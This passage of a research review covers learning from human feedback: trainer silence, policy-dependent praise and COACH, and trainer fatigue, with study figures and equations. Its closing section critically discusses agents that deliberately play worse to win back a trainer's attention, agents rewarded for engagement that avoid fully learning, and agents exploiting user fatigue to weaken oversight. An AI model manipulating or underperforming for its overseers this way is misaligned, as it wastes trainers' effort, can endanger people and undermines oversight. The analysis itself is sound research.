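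Such changes were uncommon in the rat-chasing task. In the first study, trainers used the same strategy in both halves of the session in 85 per cent of sessions. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, in 10 of the 64 sessions that began as reward-focused. Loftin, Peng and colleagues note in *Learning Something from Nothing* that this change often accompanied an improvement in the dog's performance. But these trainers started punishing mistakes they had previously ignored, so they reacted to more kinds of behaviour. Across both volunteer studies, only 3 of the 227 sessions changed to the inactive strategy. Satisfied trainers could end the session, as in Sophie's Kitchen, so they had little reason to continue without giving feedback.

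Loftin and colleagues suggest extending the model to strategies that change, but do not do so. One way would be to estimate the strategy from recent steps alone. This would work badly after a trainer goes quiet, when the estimate matters most, because those steps would contain little explicit feedback.

### Trainers who are not watching

Silence may also mean that the trainer has stopped paying attention. Loftin and colleagues used only sessions that the trainer had deliberately ended, and they infer from the rarity of inactive trainers that people were engaged. That is reasonable for a short task with a new rat every two seconds, but it does not rule out inattention in the command-learning task, where most sessions were inactive.

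In the model, if the punishment-focused trainer looks away half the time, whatever the agent is doing, the probability of silence rises to 0.87 after a correct action and 0.63 after a wrong one. The ratio of these probabilities falls from 2.85 to 1.38. I-SABL can learn this because silence is common after both kinds of action. Steady inattention therefore makes silence weaker evidence that an action was correct, but doesn't turn it into evidence of a mistake. A trainer who leaves halfway through is more dangerous. If the agent keeps using the ratio of 2.85, ten silences after the trainer has left multiply the odds that whatever it is doing is correct by about 35,000.

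Peng and colleagues propose a separate testing phase, in which the trainer watches but cannot give feedback, then either accepts the behaviour or returns to training. The agent would then rely on the trainer's decision instead of guessing what the silence meant.

Robotics researchers have studied a related kind of silence, in which a person supervises a robot and takes over the controls when necessary. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision as

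P(take over) = Φ(gap − c)

The gap is how much better the person's own action would be than what they expect the robot to do, c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With c = 1, the person takes over 16 per cent of the time when the gap is 0 and 84 per cent when it is 2, so they are 5.3 times as likely to leave the robot alone at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 2. With c = 3, they are only 1.2 times as likely. If intervening takes more effort as the session goes on, the supervisor's silence therefore reveals less and less about how well the robot is doing, but the model keeps c fixed. In the model, silence also depends on trust, because the person decides whether to take over before seeing what the robot does. In simulation the method equalled or beat five others on four tasks, although the simulated supervisors followed the same model that the learner assumed.

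Evidence from people supports interpreting silence as "carry on" in this setting. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot was making less progress just before they took over than at other times, so silence tended to accompany normal progress. The takeovers were unreliable, since the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) used both a driver's interventions and their absence to teach a car to avoid collisions, with about a minute of human control.

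Other researchers deal with absence directly. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) points out that earlier methods don't distinguish an absent teacher from one who is watching in silence. *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018) assumes that the robot knows whether someone is watching. The robot tries new actions when someone is, and otherwise prefers actions that people have already approved.

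In the 2019 version, the robot also asks for attention when it knows no approved action for its situation, with a minimum interval between requests. In a study, twelve people taught the robot while copying out words by hand. They gave 48.5 per cent less feedback than with the earlier method and copied 77.5 per cent more words, and the robot performed no worse. But with either method, the robot learns nothing from the silence of a teacher who is watching.

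## People judge improvement, so praise fades

Praise can also fade while the trainer is still teaching. Someone may praise a dog warmly the first time it sits on command and barely react the hundredth time. People may be judging each action against the agent's current behaviour, so good actions get less praise as they become normal. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of feedback policy-dependent. TAMER, SABL and Advise instead assume that an action in a given state deserves the same feedback however the agent usually behaves.

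### One step, three histories

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested that assumption with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible while keeping off the green squares. After every step, they set a slider that ran from punishments, such as scolding or a mild electric shock, to praise and treats. The experimenters coded the responses from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at 0.

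Before training, each person learned that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and saw examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but began with a detour to the left, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

Training lasted three rounds, and the dog followed a script whatever feedback it received. Its behavior was bad, alright or good in the first two rounds, depending on the group, and always alright in the third. Everyone therefore judged the same first step of the third round, and the groups differed only in how the dog had behaved before.

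| Group | Rounds 1 and 2 | Round 3 | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Bad | Alright | 9.8 | 24 |
| Steady | Alright | Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Degrading | Good | Alright | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback in each group differed significantly from zero. The improving group also differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part, but their averages, spreads and test results fit roughly 15 to 20 per group. Reactions varied a lot. In the improving group, the median was 24 but the mean was only 9.8, so some people must have punished the step.

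Fatigue can't explain this result, because all three groups had trained for the same number of rounds.

### What the advantage account predicts

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, and V(s) is the current policy's average value from that state.

Suppose an agent can choose a good action worth 1 or a bad action worth 0. If it picks the good action half the time, the state's value V is 0.5 and the good action's advantage over V is 0.5. If it picks the good action 90 per cent of the time, V rises to 0.9, so the good action's advantage falls to 0.1, while the bad action's is −0.9. Praise based on advantage should therefore fade as the agent learns, but criticism of its lapses should not.

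The formula describes how strong feedback is, whereas front-loading concerns how often people give it. Strength affects frequency if trainers ignore small differences. The last column of this table shows the feedback rate for a trainer who reacts only to advantages of at least 0.2 in either direction.

| Good action chosen | Advantage of good action | Advantage of bad action | Feedback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
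| 10% | 0.9 | −0.1 | 10%, all praise |
| 50% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.1 | −0.9 | 10%, all criticism |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.99 | 1%, all criticism |

Late in training, the key presses of a trainer who judges improvement look just like those of a satisfied teacher who corrects only mistakes. The two differ at the start, when the first gives a hopeless agent little criticism because its mistakes are no worse than usual. Two observations hint at this. The museum visitors' feedback rose before it fell, and one of Loftin and colleagues' participants tolerated the dog's early mistakes but punished mistakes once the dog had learned. Both have other possible explanations. For example, the visitors may have needed time to learn the controls.

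### Three teaching schemes

Behaviour analysts, who study how rewards and punishments change behaviour, teach animal trainers to give feedback that depends on the animal's current behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues describe three such schemes and show that the advantage produces all three.

Diminishing returns means gradually reducing praise for a good action as the learner adopts it. This saves the trainer effort and removes the need for a formal end to training, because a learner that behaves well receives less and less feedback. An action's advantage similarly approaches 0 as its probability approaches 1, because V(s) approaches the action's value.

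Differential feedback means varying the strength of a reaction with the size of the improvement or deterioration, so the learner can tell which behaviour matters most. The advantage varies in this way by definition.

Policy shaping (unrelated to the algorithm of that name) means praising an imperfect action while it is still an improvement and criticising it later. If three actions are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, the middle action has an advantage of about 0.5 when the agent almost always takes the worst action, and about −0.5 once it almost always takes the best. This feedback always gives the learner a direction in which to move, even if it would never find the best action by chance.

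### How COACH learns

In actor-critic algorithms, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, replaces the critic with a human trainer.

The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. Let ρ be the total discounted reward the policy earns on average from the start of the task. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives the direction in which to change θ to increase ρ fastest:

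∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to raise that probability, and d(s) is how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted. The formula gives more weight to valuable actions, especially in states the agent visits often.

The agent can't try every action in every state at once, so it estimates this sum one step at a time. Because it takes some actions more often than others, it would count the common ones too heavily. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for this and gives a change of

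α × Q(s, a) × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where α is the step size. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) makes no difference on average. The probabilities in each state always add up to 1, so any changes in them add up to 0, and a term that is the same for every action cancels out. What remains is the advantage, and COACH puts the trainer's feedback f in its place:

θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

If the trainer gives no feedback, f is 0 and the policy stays as it is.

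In the two-action example, let a single number θ control the probability p of the good action through p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). The factor ∇π / π is then 1 − p after the good action and −p after the bad one. At p = 0.9, praise of 0.1 raises θ by 0.1 × 0.1 × α = 0.01α, and criticism of −0.9 raises it by 0.81α. In ten typical steps, nine instances of praise contribute 0.09α in total and one criticism contributes 0.81α. Criticism therefore accounts for nine tenths of the remaining learning, so the agent loses little if the trainer stops praising but keeps correcting mistakes.

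Live training needs two additions. People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, so COACH credits feedback to the action the agent took d steps earlier. People also skip many steps, so the algorithm keeps an eligibility trace e, a fading record of recent choices that lets one reaction affect several of them:

e ← λ × e + ∇π(s′, a′) / π(s′, a′)

θ ← θ + α × f × e

Here s′ and a′ are the state and action from d steps ago, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the record fades. In the robot trials described below, the agent acted every 33 milliseconds and d was 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds. With λ = 0.95, an action one second before the credited one has 21 per cent of its weight. With λ = 0.9999, an action one minute before it has 83 per cent of its weight. The trainer could choose between the two traces by pressing different buttons.

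### What the convergence result assumes

COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. The proof requires the trainer's average feedback on an action to equal Q(s, a) minus some amount that depends only on the state. The advantage meets this condition, but to supply it exactly the trainer would have to know the agent's policy, which real trainers can only estimate from what the agent does. A trainer who ignores advantages smaller than 0.2 breaks the condition, although in the example this reduces learning at 90 per cent by only a tenth.

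*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) identifies another weakness of COACH, which gives all steps equal weight even though the policy gradient formula discounts later ones. In the paper's example, going left earns 4 points and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Going right is better if the discount factor is below 0.6, but an agent that receives these points as feedback and ignores the discount learns to go left. Shah and colleagues still expect COACH to converge if the feedback consists of true advantages.

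Their own version, E-COACH, multiplies each change by the discount factor once for every step since the start. They present proofs that it converges whether the feedback is task rewards, right-or-wrong labels or advantages. The proof for labels assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy, but the preceding proof shows only that it reaches a local optimum or a saddle point, where learning can stall. All the proofs also assume a consistent trainer who evaluates every step, so they don't cover someone who stops giving feedback.

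### Simulated trainers and a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adds up expected future rewards. The agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid to a goal worth 5 points, and the direct route led through six squares that each deducted a point. A simulated trainer gave one of three kinds of feedback: the task's own points, mostly right-or-wrong signals for each step, or the exact advantage under the agent's current policy. They ran each combination 99 times.

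| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task points | Learned well | Sometimes failed | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
| Right or wrong | Poor | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Advantage | Slow; 14% of runs still did poorly after 100 rounds | Poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

COACH's success with advantages is unsurprising, because the simulated trainer gave it exactly the signal its update rule requires. TAMER's failures are weak evidence against the original algorithm, because this test used a simplified version that added up the feedback for each action instead of learning to predict it.

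The robot trials used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller whose buttons gave −1, +1 or +4. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, including following a ball and backing away from it. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that combined earlier lessons.

In one trial, TAMER unlearned a behaviour because of praise. The trainer gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. That single reward was less than TAMER had predicted, so its predicted reward for staying still dropped below the one for driving forward, and the robot drove off. In COACH, even weak praise makes the praised action more likely.

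These trials show that a robot can learn from fading praise. They are not evidence that people's praise naturally fades, because the only trainer had helped design the algorithm and deliberately reduced the praise.

### Deep COACH

The original COACH used hand-designed image features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced Deep COACH, which replaces these features with a neural network that learns from screen images in the video game Minecraft. They trained the network's first layers in advance on 10,000 images and then froze them, so feedback only had to adjust two small layers. Deep COACH also stores each stretch of up to ten steps that ends in a reaction and learns from it repeatedly. A further term in the update keeps the actions' probabilities close together, so a few reactions are enough to change which action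 is most likely.

Two of the researchers trained agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room clockwise. Both tasks took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred reactions. The original COACH, given the same image features, sometimes repeated one action indefinitely, whatever feedback it received.

The trainers gave less feedback as the agents improved. On the gold-block task, most of the feedback was criticism given early on. On the patrol task, feedback rose briefly near the end, when the agent forgot part of what it had learned, and then almost stopped. Arumugam and colleagues see this decline as a sign of policy-dependent feedback, but trainers would also give less feedback if they were simply satisfied with the agent. The trainers also knew the theory, which may have influenced their feedback. The late rise is evidence against simple fatigue, since tired trainers would have been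 less likely to respond to new mistakes.

One way Deep COACH departs from the advantage account is by reusing old feedback. It corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take the stored action, but not for changes in how a person would judge that action, so early praise for a mediocre action continues to encourage it after the agent has learned a better one.

Second, the agent always takes its most likely action, although the theory requires it to sample actions according to their probabilities. Arumugam and colleagues chose this because trainers find erratic behaviour hard to judge. However, if three actions have probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the trainer sees the first one every time. Its advantage relative to that behaviour is zero, even though the policy is still far from settled.

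### Do people produce advantages?

Later researchers have largely accepted this account. *CREW* (2024), which introduces a platform for research on teams of people and AI, credits COACH with addressing inconsistent human feedback by modelling the feedback as an advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* states as an established finding that trainers judge improvement over current behaviour.

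The dog experiment supports only part of this. If the bad, alright and good routes are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, the alright route is 0.5 better than usual for the improving dog, no different for the steady dog and 0.5 worse for the degrading dog. People praised the improving dog, as expected, but they criticised the steady dog at least as harshly as the degrading one, when they should have been neutral towards it. They may have been annoyed that the steady dog had ignored two rounds of correction. Or they may have judged every dog against the best route and been lenient with the one that had improved. The praise could also be a contrast effect, in which a mediocre performance looks better after a bad one.

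In a longer and stricter test, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked 41 people to train a virtual dog to follow a garden path to a house. The dog was scripted to improve over four simulated days and then make no mistakes for seven. Praise for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.047 a day on a scale from −1 to 1. It still averaged 0.43 on the twelfth day, although these steps had long been routine, so their advantage was about zero.

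The trainers had noticed that the dog was doing well. Their daily ratings of its ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with its true ability while that ability was changing. Their ratings of its improvement were less accurate, with an average correlation of 0.49, which fits poorly with the theory that people judge improvement. But the evidence on how accurately people rate improvement is inconsistent. For an earlier group of 37 people, the 2019 article gives a correlation of 0.44, while the first report of the same experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), gives 0.85. The 2015 report also suggests that some teachers were deliberately weaning the dog off rewards, in which case they planned the decline and it did not reflect a change in how good the step seemed.

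The garden task allows another test. Without discounting, a step's advantage is the reward it earns plus the value of the place it leads to, minus the value of the place it leaves. If neither step earns a reward, moving from a place worth 3 to one worth 4 has an advantage of 1, and moving back has an advantage of −1. Over a round trip, the values of the places cancel, leaving only the reward earned on the way. A dog that walks up the path, cuts through the flower bed and returns to the start has achieved nothing, so its advantages should add up to zero or less.

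People's feedback on this six-step loop added up to more than zero. When 39 people judged isolated steps by different dogs, the total averaged 1.20. Among the 37 who trained a single dog, it was 0.67 after two perfect days. Among the 41 who saw seven perfect days, it was 0.19, which Ho and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Longer training brought the feedback closer to what we would expect if it tracked advantages. But 16 of the 39 people who judged isolated steps tended to praise any step that stayed on the path, even one that led away from the house.

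Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate which actions are right. That explains why people keep praising the dog after it has learned the task, but not why their praise weakens.

People may use yet another standard when they compare clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that their choices depend less on the total reward in a clip than on regret, which measures how far the decisions in it fall short of the best possible ones. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that judging by regret amounts to adding up advantages under the best policy instead of the agent's current one. In the two-action example, these advantages stay at 0 for the good action and −1 for the bad one, however much the agent improves. But people can compare two clips without knowing how the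 agent usually behaves, so these results don't show what standard they use when they watch it learn.

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses a fixed standard. Its algorithm takes praise to mean that the action is as good as the best one available, whatever the agent currently tends to do. Old praise therefore remains valid as the policy changes, which suits algorithms that learn from stored experience.

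People seem to have a fairly stable idea of which actions are right, but also adjust their feedback to what the agent has been doing. This mixture fits the evidence better than a pure advantage does. COACH can tolerate it to some extent, since it also learned well from right-or-wrong feedback in the simulations. But the mixture makes the drop in feedback harder to explain. Ho and colleagues required a response to every step, so they found that praise became weaker, but couldn't test whether it also became less frequent. A trainer using an approval key who still thinks a step deserves feedback of 0.43 has to decide whether the key is worth pressing.

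## Teachers lose interest, and agents can win it back

A trainer who has watched Tetris pieces fall for half an hour may lose interest and stop giving feedback even though the agent still plays badly. If feedback declines for this reason, the agent loses training data that the trainer could still have provided. If the feedback rate falls from 60 to 10 per cent halfway through 1,000 steps, the trainer gives 250 fewer judgements than they would have at the original rate.

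If boredom causes the decline, anything that renews the trainer's interest should restore the feedback, even if the way the agent learns doesn't change. Researchers have tried having the agent play badly on purpose and showing trainers bar charts and leaderboards. Some of these methods produced much more feedback, but the evidence that they produced better agents is weak.

### An agent that plays worse when feedback wanes

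Children who misbehave often get more attention from their teachers. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested whether misbehaving also gets more attention for a TAMER agent that plays Tetris. They split trainers, who were students at the University of Texas, into three groups. The 19 people in the greedy group had an ordinary agent, which always chose the placement with the highest predicted feedback. The 30 in the reactive group had an agent that chose worse placements when they gave less feedback. The 30 in the yoked group also had a misbehaving agent, but its behaviour depended on the feedback of a matched person in the reactive group, so they could not stop the bad play by giving more feedback.

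The reactive agent measured its trainer's attention with two running totals. At each step it multiplied both by 0.2, then added 1 to b, and added 1 to a only if the trainer had given feedback:

a ← 0.2 × a + (1 if feedback, otherwise 0)

b ← 0.2 × b + 1

The recency-weighted feedback rate is a / b. After a long run of feedback it is 1. One step without feedback cuts it to 0.2 and a second cuts it to 0.04, while one reaction after a long silence raises it to 0.8. The agent was therefore responding to the last step or two rather than to a gradual loss of interest, so a trainer who gave no feedback on one unremarkable placement could expect a worse one next.

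The agent ranked all possible placements by predicted feedback and picked out five: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down, the median and the worst. It then chose one of the five at random, with the worse ones becoming more likely as the feedback rate fell.

Knox and colleagues expected the reactive group to give the most feedback and train the best agents. In the full sample, feedback rates did not differ significantly between the groups. The greedy agents performed significantly better than the reactive ones (p = 0.015) and the yoked ones (p = 0.024), even though the researchers switched the misbehaviour off for the tests.

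A difference in feedback appeared only among successful trainers, whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines a game. Knox and colleagues looked at this subset because a bad move stands out only once the agent can play well. From the 161st placement on, successful reactive trainers gave feedback more often than successful greedy ones, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

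The filter may have produced even this result. It kept 16 of the 19 greedy trainers but only 10 of the 30 in each of the two groups with misbehaving agents, partly because removing one member of a matched pair also removed the other. People who give little feedback are less likely to end up with a good agent, so the filter favours frequent responders. Feedback rates were higher in all three groups after the filter and rose most in the two with misbehaving agents, as this kind of selection would produce. Knox and colleagues say they established a causal link between misbehaviour and a teacher's attention, but these data don't support a claim that strong.

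The trainers may also have felt little boredom. The successful reactive trainers responded to more than four fifths of placements, and the analysis covers only 800 placements per person. Knox and colleagues had already excluded nine people who hardly responded, the trainers whose interest an attention-seeking agent most needs to win back.

### Charts that keep people training

In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2016), Li, Whiteson and colleagues changed what trainers could see but not how the agent played. The 51 trainers in their analysis trained a Tetris agent over the internet, as often as they liked, for up to seven days. The control group saw only the game. A second group also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and a third saw a chart of its uncertainty about each placement.

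The uncertainty score measures how far the current situation is from those in which the trainer has already given feedback. The agent finds the three most similar ones and combines their distances:

U = 0.55 × d₁ + 0.3 × d₂ + 0.15 × d₃

If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, U is 3.2. When the trainer reacts, the current situation becomes one with feedback, at a distance of 0. The nearest distances are then 0, 2 and 4, and U falls to 1.2. The bar shrinks by the same amount whether the trainer presses the right key or the wrong one.

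| Group | Trainers | Steps trained, compared with control | Key presses, compared with control | Final score (lines per game) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 16 | – | – | 927 |
| Performance chart | 16 | 565% more | 165% more | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty chart | 19 | 274% more | 390% more | 645 |

The percentages come from an earlier report of the same study, *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013). The 2016 article reports that the uncertainty-chart group gave 3.9 "times more" feedback than the control group and the performance-chart group gave 1.7 "times more". If the percentages are right, these groups gave 4.9 and 2.7 times as much as the control group. Both increases were statistically significant.

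The two charts seem to have worked differently. Trainers with the performance chart trained for 6.65 times as many steps as the control group but made only 2.65 times as many key presses, so they gave about 60 per cent less feedback per step. Trainers with the uncertainty chart gave about 30 per cent more feedback per step than the control group.

Li and colleagues also plotted how much feedback people gave in every 200 steps. Feedback tailed off soonest in the control group, where everyone had stopped by step 2,800. It lasted longer in the group that saw the performance chart and fell most slowly in the group that saw the uncertainty chart, where some people were still giving feedback after 6,000 steps.

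Drop-out may distort this plot, as it may in the museum study. When a trainer stopped, Li and colleagues kept using the agent's last score in later score averages. They don't say how they treated these trainers in the feedback plot, so much of the control group's decline may come from people who left. The software also switched off a training session when the trainer gave no feedback, so a satisfied trainer silently watching a good agent could look the same as one who had left.

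The totals don't depend on how the plot treats people who left. Li and colleagues assigned trainers to the three groups at random, and the agents learned the same way in each, so the charts must have caused most of the extra training. This is the best evidence that trainers often stop while they still have feedback to give, but it doesn't show that they were bored. A chart of past scores may also have made people less satisfied by showing them that their agent had stopped improving.

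The effect on the agents is much less certain. Their final scores were far apart, at 645, 927 and 1,242 lines, but neither chart's group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.24 for uncertainty and 0.27 for performance). Li and colleagues still conclude that the performance chart led to substantially better agents, but 16 to 19 trainers per group are too few to establish that when scores vary this much.

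### Competition and facial expressions

A leaderboard gives trainers a reason to care how their agent compares with others. *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of 85 people on Facebook. Some trainers saw a leaderboard of their friends' agents, and others saw the leaderboard and also received notifications about their ranking when they were not using the app. Both groups trained for longer and gave more feedback than people without a leaderboard, and their agents scored higher. The notifications raised the mean training time further but lowered the median, so they probably motivated only a few enthusiasts.

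Trainers who moved the mouse over the leaderboard more often had better agents, with correlations of about 0.7. This could mean competition improves training, but people whose agents are winning also have more reason to look.

The two reports of this study give different results for the notifications. Li and colleagues found in 2014 that the notifications led to more training but no better agents. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2018) reports that the notifications did improve learning, and also evaluates the agents with a score closer to what trainers may have been trying to teach. Whether extra feedback helps can depend on whose goal the score represents. For example, the museum visitors who taught Mario to collect mushrooms lost points for it, though they may have got the behaviour they wanted.

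In the museum, competition had a tiny effect. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) reports that the leaderboard increased the number of steps with feedback, but the effect size was r = 0.10 (p = 0.05), or about 1 per cent of the variation between trainers. The effect was smaller and not significant among visitors who had also been asked to use facial expressions. Everyone in the museum already saw a chart of their agent's scores, so the leaderboard may have added less.

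If people tire of pressing keys, an agent might instead read approval from their faces, which would take them no extra effort. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a neural network to tell from two seconds of video whether a visitor was pressing the approval or the disapproval key. Guessing would have been right about half the time. The network was right 66 per cent of the time for visitors with no special instructions, and 78 per cent for those who had a leaderboard and had been asked to use their faces.

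They then retrained the agents on recorded games, using the network's predictions in place of the key presses. In the group with 78 per cent accuracy, the agents scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 when they learned from the true sign of every key press. In the other groups, the agents did little better than with random feedback.

The network judged faces only when the visitor was pressing a key, so the experiment replaced feedback that people had already given. It does not show whether facial expressions can replace feedback once a trainer stops pressing keys, since a bored face may not reveal what the trainer thinks of the agent.

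### Tired trainers who still have to answer

*A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, a 2024 survey, reports that tired trainers give less feedback and worse feedback. Trainers who must answer an agent's queries can't give less, so fatigue can only make their answers worse.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes a small example from outside agent training, in which three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. Batches with more texts of one kind would also produce longer runs. But for two of the three people, runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply, which suggests that they were no longer reading carefully.

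The burden also depends on the format of the question. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave. Participants completed about 41 of the 153 pairwise comparisons in a full set before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. Describing their preferences in their own words took them just over six minutes and was much less tiring. These participants had severe motor impairments, so the figures don't carry over to other trainers, but they show how quickly a feedback budget can exceed what a person can give.

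Careless answers do less harm if they are random, because they partly cancel out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens if strain pushes people's preferences in the same direction. Suppose that rested people prefer a careful answer to a soothing one 70 per cent of the time, and strained people 40 per cent of the time. If half of the judgements come from each state, the careful answer is preferred 55 per cent of the time in the data, and collecting more judgements in the same conditions only makes the reward model's estimate of that figure more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not yet measured such a shift.

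Research on remedies is also at an early stage. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes a system that assigns work according to people's mood and fatigue, but tests it only on simulated people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviewers who spend less and less time on each decision while approving just as many. This check would be useful for trainers too, because it could help distinguish bored trainers from satisfied ones who may still be looking carefully.

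Prompting people for feedback also has drawbacks. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had people in virtual reality judge how a robot moved around them. Volunteered feedback matched people's sense of safety more closely than requested feedback did. A system that asks for feedback whenever people stop giving it may therefore collect more answers, but less informative ones.

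### Why more feedback need not produce a better agent

When the uncertainty chart got people to give feedback where they would otherwise have stayed silent, the agents did no better and perhaps did worse. This casts doubt on the attention explanation's assumption that the missing feedback would have been as good as the rest.

Li and colleagues suspected that these trainers sometimes pressed a key just to shrink the bar. To test this, they took the control group's recorded training and replaced some of the silences with random praise or criticism. When they filled a quarter of the silences, the agents' final scores and average uncertainty came close to those of the group with the chart. This makes the explanation plausible, but they chose a quarter because it fitted, and filling half of the silences matched the uncertainty scores better after the first 400 steps. The drop in performance they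 were trying to reproduce was also not statistically significant.

Random feedback can mislead an agent even though it averages out to zero. Suppose that two placements each come up 100 times and that the agent learns the average feedback for each:

- The trainer praises placement A 20 times and is otherwise silent, so its average is 1.
- The trainer praises placement B 72 times and criticises it 18 times, so its average is 54 / 90 = 0.6.

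The agent prefers A. If the trainer fills a quarter of the silences with random key presses, A receives 20 of them and B receives 2.5 on average. A's average drops to 20 / 40 = 0.5, while B's only drops to 54 / 92.5 = 0.58. The agent now prefers B, the wrong placement, even though it has 20 per cent more feedback.

Much of the extra feedback was also poorly timed, because the agents in the Tetris study made almost all their progress in the first few hundred steps and the feedback came long after that. Trainers with the uncertainty chart also spread their feedback over a wider range of board shapes, including boards with a tall stack in the middle. Trainers who concentrated on fewer shapes trained better agents.

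Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for why their misbehaving agents learned less. Bad placements may have frustrated the trainers and made their feedback worse. Or the feedback may have been accurate but about the wrong moves, teaching the agent to tell terrible moves from mediocre ones when it needed to tell the best from the second best. Their agent predicted feedback with a simple weighted sum, so fitting the bad moves more closely could even have made its predictions for good moves less accurate. To decide between the explanations, they suggest keeping the recorded moves but replacing all the trainers' feedback with the output of one fixed rule. If the misbehaving agents still learned less, the cause would be the moves rather than worse feedback from the trainers.

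Researchers seldom collect the data needed to distinguish how much feedback people give from how useful it is. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of human-robot collaboration and found that the most common measure of feedback was the number of data points, which eight studies reported. Two studies looked at whether the feedback was correct, and one looked at its timing.

### Should an agent manipulate its teacher?

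Reinforcement learning researchers usually call any action other than the apparent best one "exploration", because the agent takes it to find out whether it is better. Knox and colleagues point out that their agent made bad moves for a different reason, to change what the trainer did. They describe this as manipulation, or possibly as punishment for inattention, and warn that an agent that can do this should not always do so, because it demands effort from the trainer.

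Performing badly on purpose does the most harm when the trainer has gone quiet because they are satisfied. The reactive agent cannot tell satisfaction from boredom, so it responds to the silence by spoiling the behaviour the trainer liked. A trainer who doesn't know the rule will probably conclude that the agent has forgotten what it learned, and will spend time correcting deliberate mistakes. In Tetris this wastes some effort, but a robot that drives badly to get its supervisor's attention could injure someone.

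Teaching succeeds when the agent no longer needs the teacher, but an agent designed to maximise its feedback rate would do best by never fully learning the task. Knox and colleagues programmed the misbehaviour with a fixed rule. A more capable agent rewarded for engagement might discover similar tactics without anyone intending it.

An agent can also manipulate a person by taking advantage of their fatigue instead of rousing them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which could mean that the agent is adapting to weaker oversight or encouraging it.

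Charts and leaderboards are more open, since the trainer can see them and decide whether to care. Yet the uncertainty chart also steered trainers towards a number that any key press would improve. In that group, trainers who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire tended to have worse agents (r = −0.73), perhaps because they were the most eager to relieve the agent's apparent uncertainty. The correlation is tentative, though, because Li and colleagues tested 24 such correlations and only some trainers filled in the questionnaire.

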